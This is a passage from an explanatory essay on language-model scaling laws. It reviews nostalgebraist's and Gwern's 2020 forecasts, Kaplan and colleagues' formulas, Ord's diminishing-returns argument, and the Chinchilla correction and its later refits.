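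He tested this on a result from OpenAI's second scaling-law paper. The paper described stages in what models learned about American presidents, in which models with 100 million parameters answered "George Washington" to every question and models with 3 billion understood the order. nostalgebraist gave the GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates and looked at how they ranked the possible next names. The smaller models often had the right name among their ten likeliest guesses. The rankings show some knowledge of the order at much smaller sizes than the top answers do, so looking only at the top answers makes that knowledge seem to arrive suddenly.

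His experience with the Tumblr account also supported this view. The account wrote more than 80,000 posts, and he moved it from a model with 774 million parameters to ones with 1.5, 2.7 and finally 6.1 billion. He could barely perceive the difference after any single upgrade, though the last model seemed a little smarter than the first. Larger models wrote sensibly for longer before they failed, but he thought they failed just as badly. In one sample, GPT-3 began with a nearly exact copy of a Wikipedia article on a Harry Potter film. It then invented a plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in a hospital wing, and ended in the style of a cheerful amateur review.

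He therefore predicted that larger language models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language work that people could almost imagine giving to GPT-3, and people would make wonderful things with them. But they wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, wasn't. Their text would sound like abstract reasoning more often, but they would remain worse at such reasoning than at other tasks, and little would come of it. He allowed that they might one day form part of an AGI.

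Another LessWrong commenter expected a firmer limit, arguing that GPT models extract shallow patterns from text and will basically stop improving once they have extracted them all. The commenter compared them with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which quickly became very good at chess and Go and then leveled off, but admitted that the comparison was weak because AlphaZero might have approached the limit of how well those games can be played.

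### Small improvements over many steps

The most substantial reply to nostalgebraist's second essay came from janus, a writer who had experimented extensively with GPT-3 and counted themselves among the enthusiasts. janus agreed that a model's accuracy on single tokens might improve gradually, and argued that its usefulness could still jump. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. The chance of finishing is the chance of getting a single token right, raised to the hundredth power:

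| Chance that each token is acceptable | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Two modest-looking improvements make a hopeless tool fairly reliable. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and always fatal, a simplification janus acknowledged.

nostalgebraist hadn't considered this argument before and took it seriously. He pointed out that ordinary writing also takes many steps, yet its quality improves smoothly. His explanation was that even small models nearly always choose an acceptable next word, and that an odd choice needn't spoil the rest. Jumps should therefore appear only on tasks where added scale carries a model through the critical range of accuracy. He thought that this might explain why GPT-3's arithmetic, the one exception he had noticed, had improved so abruptly.

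More exceptions soon emerged. After writing his draft, nostalgebraist learned of preliminary results that BIG-Bench, a project that measures language models on a large and varied set of tasks, had presented in May 2021. Performance improved smoothly on two of the four example tasks and changed suddenly on the other two at around 100 billion parameters. These results weakened his claim that scale hardly ever produces a sudden change, although they didn't show how many such changes lay between GPT-3 and AGI.

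### How the predictions fared

The prediction that failed most clearly was about prompting. In 2020 nostalgebraist expected that people would always prefer fine-tuning for practical work, because in his own work he had got better results by spending a few days preparing examples of a task than by anything he could do without them. He assumed that OpenAI meant few-shot prompting only as a demonstration, and was surprised when it released its API soon afterwards. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using language models by typing requests, and very few of them had ever fine-tuned one. Developers do fine-tune these models to follow instructions in general, but he meant fine-tuning a model separately for each task.

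In a later review of his 2020 post, he withdrew his description of GPT-3 as about the least interesting Transformer paper imaginable that year, and wrote that he had been too confident that large Transformers are fundamentally like small ones. He still thought that too much of the paper was about matching results BERT had already achieved.

The pessimistic benchmark forecasts also did poorly. *Predictions for GPT-N* predicted that scaling would bring no great improvement on tests including HellaSwag. GPT-3 had scored 79.3% on HellaSwag with examples in its prompt, and in 2023 OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4.

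The forecast that language models would learn shallow patterns and little abstract reasoning was wrong. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The problems were new and required complete proofs, so text that merely sounded like reasoning would have earned few points. By 2026 programmers were also giving language models software tasks that took hours of work.

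Nostalgebraist's claim about scale, that larger models would be no smarter than GPT-3, is harder to judge. After 2024, developers relied increasingly on training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so recent results combine bigger models with a different kind of training and more computation at the time of answering. GPT-4 offers a better test because it came before that change. On multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI reported an average of 73.7% for the version trained only to predict text and 74.0% after further training on human feedback. Nearly all of that performance therefore came from learning to predict text, which counts against nostalgebraist's claim. It doesn't refute the claim, because OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its data, and such exams reward broad knowledge, which GPT-3 already had in some areas.

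Some of his other predictions are too vague to be proved wrong. He wrote that GPT-4 would still produce stories in which Dumbledore dies and then reappears alive, only a little less often, and almost any error rate above zero would fit that prediction. He also wrote that language models might become part of an AGI, which is compatible with nearly every account of how AGI might arrive.

Nostalgebraist's explanation of what GPT-3 lacked has held up better than his forecast. In his exchange with janus, he described his own thinking as a loop in which he produces a stretch of inner speech, judges it, and usually throws it away. GPT-3 couldn't throw away an argument that had gone wrong, because each word it produced stayed in its context and influenced the next. He suspected that reasoning would work better with a language model inside a larger program that judged its output. Newer models do check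 and abandon their own attempts before answering, but they do so in the text they generate, with one network both proposing and judging, which he hadn't expected a Transformer to learn.

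## What the loss curves said about returns to scale

Nostalgebraist and the enthusiasts agreed that loss would keep falling as models grew, but it was less clear how much each increase in compute would lower it, and people described the same curves in ways that sound contradictory. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern wrote that the jump in size from GPT-2 to GPT-3 "did not run into diminishing or negative returns". Yet four months before GPT-3, Kaplan and colleagues, who had drawn the curves he relied on, wrote that power laws bring diminishing returns as scale increases. Both statements are correct, but they describe different quantities, and a forecaster who confuses the two can be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

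### How Kaplan and colleagues measured the curves

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of about 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and at least a few other users had upvoted. It contains about 23 billion tokens, of which they set aside 660 million for testing. Most models trained for 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or about six passes through the collection.

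"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" measured the effect of size by training models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on the whole text collection until the loss had nearly stopped falling. To measure the effect of data, it trained a 36-layer model on portions of the collection and stopped each run once the loss on the test text no longer improved. Training sets across the study ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Results from the smallest sets fitted the formulas poorly, perhaps because a model could run through one of them in only 40 steps and soon began to overfit. Compute required no separate experiment, because the paper could use the training records of models of many sizes and find which model had the lowest loss for each amount of computation.

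"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" compared networks of different shapes with roughly the same number of parameters. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower ones. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly, and the main exceptions were networks with a single layer or extreme proportions. This could encourage anyone hoping to build much larger models, since engineers apparently didn't need to find a special design for each new size.

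The finding that shape mattered little applied only to Transformers. LSTMs, an older recurrent design, predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens, where a model has more context to draw on. The curves were also neat partly because Kaplan and colleagues left the parameters that encode tokens and their positions out of their count. Networks of different depths then fell onto a single line, whereas depth had seemed to matter a good deal when those parameters were included.

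### The three formulas

Each formula gives the loss L, in nats per token, when only one factor limits performance. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute in PF-days:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the fraction in the first formula is about 58,700, and raising that to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30 nats. The large constants are the values of N, D and C at which the loss would be exactly 1 nat. They depend on how the tokenizer divides up text, so Kaplan and colleagues attached no deeper meaning to them. The exponents matter more here because they determine how quickly the loss falls:

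| Factor | Exponent | Cut in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

Compute has a smaller exponent than model size or data because extra compute has to be divided between enlarging the model and training it on more text. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that the best use of ten times as much compute was to train a model about five times larger on about twice as much text, though later research revised that split.

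A small difference in the exponent greatly changes how much compute is needed to lower the loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted two compute curves. The first used their training runs as carried out and had an exponent of 0.057. The second corrected for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between one adjustment of its parameters and the next, and had an exponent of 0.050. They recommended the corrected curve for predictions. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute on the corrected curve, and about 190,000 times as much on the uncorrected one.

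"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" offered no theory that explained any of its formulas, and it described the relations with model size and compute as especially mysterious. It warned that, without a theory, it was difficult to know when to trust the curves.

### How GPT-3 extended the compute curve

GPT-3 was the first large test of the curve beyond the range in which researchers had fitted it. Brown and colleagues found that the trend continued, using the training curves of their eight models and six much smaller ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters.

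The January formula, fitted to models no larger than GPT-2, gives a loss of 1.76 nats at GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days of training compute. The line in the GPT-3 paper, L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, gives 1.73. The two differ by less than 2%, although GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and OpenAI had changed the mixture of training text and doubled the length of passage the model could process at once.

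Brown and colleagues anticipated the objection that the larger models might only be learning irrelevant quirks of their training text. They answered that lower loss had brought consistent gains across a wide range of language tasks. This claim about the value of lower loss needs evidence other than the loss curve.

### Diminishing returns on a straight line

An input has diminishing returns when each added unit of it achieves less than the one before. Kaplan and colleagues' compute formula shows how strongly this applies to training:

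| Compute (PF-days) | Loss (nats) | Fall from the row above | Fall per added PF-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | | |
| 10 | 2.37 | 0.29 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 0.26 | 0.0029 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 0.23 | 0.00026 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 0.20 | 0.000023 |

A PF-day added in the last step lowers the loss about 1/1,400 as much as one added in the first. The five points still lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes.

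The philosopher Toby Ord thought that this way of plotting the results had misled people. In *The Scaling Paradox*, his 2025 essay for Forethought, he pointed out that the charts in the scaling-law paper are cropped so that each line runs from one corner to the opposite one, which makes the visible slope meaningless. The axes show that loss halves, from 6 to 3, as compute rises a millionfold, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ PF-days.

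Ord then worked out the resources needed to reach a given accuracy. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, so that halving loss doubles accuracy, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as about the 11th power, and the parameters as about the 13th. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the computation it requires grows as some fixed power of its size, but in practice that power rarely exceeds 3. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, Ord agreed that the relation had held over many orders of magnitude, but called it "a pretty bad scaling relationship".

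His is only one possible measure of accuracy, and others make the same improvement look enormous. The last step in the table lowers the loss by 0.20 nats per token, or 20 nats over a passage of 100 tokens. The better model therefore gives a typical passage of that length about e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times the probability that the weaker model does. The 11% cut in loss and the 500-million-fold gain in probability are measures of the same change, and neither measures whether the better model can write a working program.

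The claim in 2020 that scaling showed no diminishing returns could therefore have meant three things. If it meant that each added unit of compute reduced loss by as much as the one before, it was false, and Kaplan and colleagues had already explained why. If it meant that results had stayed on the trend, it was correct at the scales tested so far. If it meant that each further cut in loss was as useful as earlier ones, the loss curves could not show whether it was true.

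Gwern seems to have meant that the trend had held. He wrote that GPT-3 had not reached a size at which gains practically stop or require impossible increases. His projection allowed for "harder diminishing returns" further on, which implies that milder ones already applied. But a reader who saw only the summary at the top of his essay could easily conclude that doubling the budget would double the benefit.

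Diminishing returns don't by themselves make further scaling a bad investment. Ord suggested that Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei were impressed by the scaling laws because developers had spent so little up to then. A big company might be able to afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the potential benefits were vast. Profits might also grow much faster than accuracy, so even a small reduction in loss could be worth a lot of money.

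Better algorithms also help, but only to a limited extent. If researchers find a method that needs a third of the compute at every point on the curve, the next halving of the loss still takes a million times more compute than the last. Ord argued that algorithmic progress up to then had been of this kind. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, gave a more favorable account of the same facts. He proposed reading the compute in the formula as "logical compute", an abstract amount of work that leaves out many details of how real machines do it. Better hardware and software can then reduce the practical burden of a given step without changing the formula. On this reading, progress can remain steady and worthwhile despite diminishing returns, as long as people keep finding such savings.

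### Whether the last reductions matter most

The usual reply to complaints about diminishing returns is that equal cuts in loss don't have equal value. In Gwern's account of training, a model learns spelling early and consistent reasoning late, which implies that the later cuts, which take more compute, are also more valuable. In his experience, the last fractions of loss seemed to make a substantial difference to the quality of a language model's text. He saw a parallel in image recognition, where models kept improving in other ways after their main score had leveled off.

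Kaplan and colleagues offered a more mathematical version. If a string of random tokens were added to every passage in the test, no model could predict them, so every model's loss would rise by the same amount and the differences between models would look smaller in percentage terms. A better measure would be how far a model's loss is above the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove. Suppose that ten times more compute lowers a model's loss from 2.0 to 1.8 nats (these figures are invented), a cut of only 10%. If 1.6 nats were irreducible, the model would have eliminated half of its reducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues didn't know the irreducible loss of English text, so they couldn't say how close their own models were to this case.

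The same paper compared language models to an economy. Total output can grow smoothly for decades while particular inventions arrive suddenly, and the growth figure can't be used to predict them. Similarly, a smooth fall in loss might conceal abrupt changes in what a model can do. This is a reason both to take small cuts in loss seriously and to distrust forecasts of abilities based on the loss curve. Kaplan and colleagues listed the link between loss and performance on real tasks as a subject for further research.

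Shortly before GPT-3, another group of researchers noted that doubling the size of the largest models had raised the best score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, by only 1.5 percentage points. They concluded that adding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was the wrong path. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues replied that the path was still promising, because GPT-3, with ten times the parameters of the previous record holder, raised the score from 68% to 76% without being shown any examples.

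A tenfold increase is about 3.4 doublings, so the gain was roughly 2.4 points per doubling. The critics were therefore wrong to expect progress to fade, but they were right that gains would become harder to achieve, since at a constant number of points per doubling, each point takes more parameters than the one before. GPT-3 then gained another ten points from a change of format. It scored 86% when the prompt contained several completed fill-in-the-blank examples, which indicated that the answer had to be a single word. The same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20%, and nobody could have learned from the average loss that the examples would help the larger model but hurt the smaller one.

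These results show that reductions in loss were useful up to GPT-3, but not that further reductions would be more useful or would bring the abilities AGI requires. They also don't rule out nostalgebraist's extreme case, in which AGI depends on the last tiny reduction in loss. He added that researchers would need a far larger test set even to distinguish such a small difference from chance.

Gwern's case is more plausible than it sounds, judging by the published figures. He estimated that a serious reasoning error adds at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss. That is about 0.0003 nats per token, at the 4.3 characters per token that Kaplan and colleagues reported for WebText2. They estimated that training the same model twice from different random starting points could change its loss by roughly 0.02 nats, more than 60 times as much. If Gwern's estimate is right, a model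 could stop making one of these errors without any visible effect on the curve. He may well be right that the last reductions in loss are the most valuable, but establishing this requires testing the models' abilities directly.

### Gwern's projection and its units

Gwern also used the curve to estimate how far GPT-3 had come and how much further a successor might go. He started from GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, which he read off a graph in the GPT-2 paper, and converted it to a loss of about 3.3. For GPT-3 he used the formula from the GPT-3 paper:

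2.57 × 3,640^−0.048 = 1.73

The same formula gives a loss of 1.24 for a hypothetical GPT-4 with a thousand times more compute. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss and that the next model might cut the loss by roughly another 30%. He asked what this second reduction would bring if the first had brought so much knowledge and such a striking ability to learn from examples.

The figure for GPT-2 is in bits, while the other two are in nats. Gwern calculates the GPT-2 figure as log₂(10) = 3.32, and a base-2 logarithm gives bits. The other two figures come from a formula that gives nats, the unit Kaplan and colleagues use for loss throughout their paper. Their compute formula confirms this, since it gives a loss of 1.76 nats for a model with GPT-3's compute. In nats, a perplexity of 10 is a loss of ln(10) = 2.30, which is also what their size formula gives for a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion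 parameters.

Gwern's essay doesn't make this correction. Applying it to his figures gives:

| Model | Gwern's figure | Loss in nats | Loss in bits | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 3.3 | 2.30 | 3.32 | |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 25% |
| Hypothetical GPT-4, 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.80 | 28% |

GPT-3 reduced the loss by about a quarter. A real halving would have contradicted the scaling law that Gwern was using. With that law's exponent of 0.048, halving the loss takes nearly 2 million times as much compute, and GPT-3 used only about 75 times as much as GPT-2, according to the estimates in Forethought's essay. The law predicts a fall of a little under 20% for that increase.

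Even the corrected comparison is rough. GPT-2's figure comes from WebText, while the formula for GPT-3 describes a training mixture that was only 22% an expanded version of WebText. The figure of 1.73 for GPT-3 was also calculated from a fitted line, not measured. The two models do divide text into tokens in the same way, so loss per token means much the same thing for both.

OpenAI gave both models two of the same tests, which avoids the problem of comparing losses on different texts. On Penn Treebank, perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it fell from 3.58 to 3.02 nats, or 16%. On LAMBADA, without examples, perplexity fell from 8.6 to 3.0 and the loss nearly halved, from 2.16 to 1.10, or 49%. But LAMBADA tests only the last words of passages, chosen because they are hard to guess without reading the whole passage. The improvement was much greater on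 these words than on ordinary text, which fits Gwern's view that averages understate what a larger model has learned.

The correction removes one of his supporting claims and strengthens another. Nobody had yet halved the loss of a model like GPT-2, so GPT-3 offered no direct evidence about what that would do. But everything that impressed people about GPT-3 had come with a loss reduction of only about a quarter, and the projected GPT-4 would bring a slightly larger one, which makes his question about the next model more pressing. The next step would also be far more expensive, since it needed a thousand times more compute, compared with about 75 times more for the previous step.

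A similar confusion affects Gwern's estimate of the distance to human performance, this time making the task look harder. He guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person. To convert this into compute, he called 1.73 a perplexity, halved it to 0.86, and calculated that reaching this figure would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. But 1.73 is a loss, and the human comparisons behind his guess used perplexity. Halving a perplexity lowers the loss by ln(2), or 0.69 nats, which would bring GPT-3 from 1.73 to 1.04. By the same formula, that takes about 40,000 times the compute, less than a fiftieth of his figure.

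The smaller number also deserves little confidence. At 4.3 characters per token, GPT-3's 2.50 bits per token is about 0.58 bits per character, which is already better than the 0.7 that Gwern gives for people. The comparison is rough, because Shannon's experiment used different text and conversions between tokens and characters are approximate. But GPT-3 clearly didn't understand what it read as well as a person does, so the human figure is a poor endpoint for a forecast.

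The GPT-4 that OpenAI released in 2023 was much smaller than the one in the projection. Ord put its training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 64 times GPT-3's. For that amount, the formula gives a loss of 1.42 nats, only 18% below GPT-3's, but Ord acknowledged that people could easily perceive the leap between the two models. This suggests that modest cuts in loss bring large improvements, though the evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenAI may also have improved its data and methods. It also leaves open how many more steps of that size AGI would take, each requiring about 70 times as much compute as the one before.

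## How far the curves could be extended

Near the end of their paper, Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that two of their formulas contradict each other at a large enough scale, so at least one of the trends had to break. GPT-3 came close to that scale four months later.

### Where two of the laws cross

The contradiction arises because Kaplan and colleagues thought the amount of training text should grow slowly. By their rule for making the best use of compute, ten times more compute calls for only about 1.8 times more text:

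training tokens ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26

Here C is the smallest amount of compute, in PF-days, that could reach a given loss. They assumed that efficient training in practice would use about twice that much.

Their data law sets a floor under the loss, because no model can do better than its training text allows. Loss falls with the 0.095 power of the data. If the data grow with the 0.26 power of compute, the floor falls with only the 0.025 power of compute (0.095 × 0.26). The compute law has the loss falling with the 0.050 power, twice as steeply. On logarithmic axes these are two straight lines with different slopes, so they have to meet. The published constants give:

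| Compute (PF-days) | Training tokens | Loss by the compute law | Lowest loss the data law allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 billion | 2.66 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 130 billion | 2.11 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 440 billion | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| 100,000 | 800 billion | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 trillion | 1.33 | 1.41 |

The last row is impossible, because the predicted loss is lower than that amount of training text allows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two lines cross at about 10⁴ PF-days, with 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. They warned that the crossing could be a factor of ten away in either direction, depending on the exact exponents. The lines in the table cross at ten times as much compute because of small differences in rounding.

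In January 2020, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" described the point where its scaling curves cross as still many orders of magnitude away. Training GPT-3 then took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of the compute at that point, or about a fifth after adjusting for the difference between actual and minimum compute.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* also conjectured that the crossing might be the point at which a Transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case the curve would level off at or before about 1.7 nats. GPT-3 makes this hard to believe. The trend line in the GPT-3 paper puts the model's loss at 1.73 nats, so if the conjecture were right, GPT-3 would have had almost nothing left to learn from text. Yet it still lost track of which characters were alive in its own stories. Either there was much more to learn from text, or a model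 could predict text almost perfectly without understanding it as people do. The second possibility would contradict a central premise of Gwern's argument.

Irpan's 2020 forecast allowed four to fifty times as much data for a network ten times larger. A separate rule from Kaplan and colleagues, for avoiding overfitting, gives 5.5 times, near the bottom of that range. Gwern's projected loss of 1.24 nats for GPT-4 lay far beyond the point where the compute and data laws cross. With a thousand times GPT-3's compute, that model would train on roughly 2 trillion tokens under the 2020 rule for allocating compute, and the data law allows no loss below about 1.4 for that amount. The model could reach 1.24 only if it trained on much more text than the rule recommended or if the data law was wrong.

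In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in models of small images. They reasoned that the compute law, the data law or the rule for dividing compute between model and data had to stop holding. They couldn't say where the curves would cross, since changing the exponent for the best model size by just 5% moved that point a long way.

Their tentative explanation was that a model that reads each passage once doesn't learn everything it could from it, so its loss stays above the minimum the data allow. Larger models learn more from each passage and get closer to that minimum. Once they reach it, their loss can fall only as fast as additional data allow, and the best balance between model size and data may change.

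### A smaller model trained on more text

In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind concluded that the recommended balance was already wrong for existing models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to find the best model size for a given amount of compute:

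1. They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time, then recorded which had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes with each. Models that were too small or too large did worse, so a plot of loss against size formed a valley with the best size at the bottom.
3. They fitted a single formula to the final losses from both sets of experiments.

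By the three methods' estimates, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the exponent at 0.73. An exponent of 0.50 means that model size and data should grow equally, so ten times more compute should be used to train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues reached a similar result on two other datasets, one of them computer code.

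The formula in the third method was:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the irreducible loss, estimated at 1.69 nats per token. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text.

They tested the result against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. For about the same compute, they trained a model called Chinchilla that was a quarter of the size and read more than four times as much text:

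| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| 62 tasks from BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| LAMBADA, final words of passages | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, without using significantly more compute. Forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla exceeded this more than a year early.

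The comparison has some weaknesses. Chinchilla also used a different training algorithm and a slightly different way of dividing text into tokens. Because it was trained on more text, its training data may have included more of the test material, although Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to tests where they thought this was less likely. They also had only two comparable runs at this scale. But Chinchilla, the smaller model, did better on such a wide range of tests that these problems probably don't explain the whole difference.

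### One budget divided two ways

A calculation with Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP shows where the gain came from. It needs reliable constants for the formula, and the original ones had a problem. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colors of points in a published chart. Their analysis showed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The new fit gives a ratio of about 20 and an irreducible loss of 1.82:

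L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

Applied to the two rules, it gives:

| | 2020 rule | 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 290 billion | 67 billion |
| Training tokens | 330 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited model size | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| Total loss, including 1.82 irreducible | 1.99 | 1.97 |

The 2020 rule leads almost exactly to Gopher. Gopher's shortage of training text adds more than twice as much loss as its limited size, so a smaller model trained on more text would reach a lower loss with the same compute. The total loss would fall by only about 1%, but the part above the irreducible loss would fall by 12%. By the same formula, a developer who used the 2022 rule could match Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

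The gap between the two rules widens as compute grows. With a hundred times Gopher's compute, the first rule gives a model with nearly 9 trillion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, while the second gives one with about 670 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

### Why the first rule favored large models

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model's parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training and lower it towards the end, which improves the final result. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run for about 130 billion tokens. When they measured the loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the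 models in the earlier study were very small.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the 2020 result, then made one change after another. These are their exponents for the best model size on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text:

| Change | Exponent |
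|---|---|
| Original method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for smaller models | 0.60 |
| End each learning-rate schedule when training ends | 0.57 |
| Instead, keep the rate constant after warmup but tune the training settings for each model size | 0.50 |

The schedule had little effect. The last layer, which turns the network's internal values into a probability for each token, had a larger effect because it accounts for much of the computation in a small model and little in a large one. The long warmup also distorted the results, because small models needed extra text just to complete it. This made the amount of text needed seem to grow slowly with model size.

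*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the difference between the two laws to how the 2020 paper counted parameters. That paper left out the parameters that encode tokens and positions, which make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models in the 2020 paper's size range, left out the same parameters, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they didn't.

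The two explanations differ in emphasis, probably because they start from different figures. Kaplan and colleagues got an exponent of 0.88 before they corrected for batch size and 0.73 afterwards. Pearce and Song explain the corrected figure, while Porian and colleagues mainly explain the uncorrected one. Both groups found that the learning-rate schedule wasn't the main cause.

GPT-3 followed the predicted loss curve, but this couldn't have revealed the mistake, because OpenAI had also put most of the extra compute into model size. The result showed that the curve held for models built that way, not whether a smaller model trained on more text would have been better.

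### What the correction did to the 2020 argument

The correction removed most of the contradiction at the crossing. If data grow with the square root of compute, the lowest loss the 2020 data law allows falls with the 0.0475 power of compute, almost as fast as the loss in the compute law, which falls with the 0.050 power. The two lines are then nearly parallel, so the point where they cross is far off. Henighan and colleagues were right to suspect the balance between model size and data, though the correction applied well before the original crossing point.

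The refitted formula also implies different returns to scale. The loss above the irreducible part falls with the 0.178 power of compute, so halving that part of the loss takes about 49 times as much compute. Halving the total loss in the 2020 formula takes a million times as much. Pearce and Song showed that much of this difference comes from the 2020 formula's missing term for irreducible loss, the small models it was fitted to, and the way parameters were counted.

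The same formula is less encouraging than it sounds for anyone expecting AGI from scale, because it leaves little loss to remove. It puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.97 nats, of which 92% is irreducible. Ten times more compute would lower the total by less than 3%, whereas the 2020 compute law predicts 11%. Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, though the formula puts its loss only about 1% lower, which suggests that even small reductions could be valuable.

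Even the amount a model can still learn from text is uncertain, because a small error in the estimated irreducible loss greatly changes the result. Chinchilla is about 0.23 nats above the irreducible loss of 1.69 in the original fit, but only 0.16 above the 1.82 in the revised fit.

Forecasts based on parameter counts had to change more. Under the 2020 rule, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have taken about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that training it optimally would take 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly 200 times as much. After 2022, someone who believed that AGI required a certain loss could therefore expect it sooner, while someone who believed it required a certain number of parameters had reason to expect it later. A developer could still train a model that large for less time than was optimal.

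### How much text larger models need

The 2020 argument treated text as cheap, because nobody had to label it and the need for it would grow slowly. After Chinchilla, the second reason no longer held. A thousandfold increase in compute called for about 32 times more text, compared with six times under the old rule. Hoffmann and colleagues gave these projections:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute relative to Gopher |
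|---|---|---|
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3's size) | 3.7 trillion | 6.7 |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 221 |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | about 22,500 |

OpenAI had assembled about half a trillion tokens for GPT-3, but a model of that size already needed more than seven times as many.

Developers soon used more text than these figures suggest. Meta's Llama 3 70B reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts at more than ten times the Chinchilla amount for its size. OLMo-7B used 17.5 times the recommended amount. The Chinchilla rule minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute but does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately overtrain small models because they are cheaper to run.

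According to the refitted formula, overtraining a smaller model sacrifices little performance and makes the model take much less compute to run, though it uses up text faster. With the compute needed to train 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the best model would have about 250 billion parameters. Its predicted loss is only about 0.01 nats lower, and it would take more than three times as much compute to run. The calculation goes well beyond the data behind the formula, so the exact difference is doubtful, but loss clearly changes little near the best size.

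By 2024, Irpan thought most internet text was already in use. If so, developers can still train on the same text several times, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained all their models on less than one full pass through their data, so their formula doesn't show how well repetition works. Better text may also help. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work that found the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower with higher-quality data. The companies that train the largest models disclose little about their data, so outsiders can't easily tell how much usable text remains or how far model-generated text has replaced it.

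### Theories of why the curves are so regular

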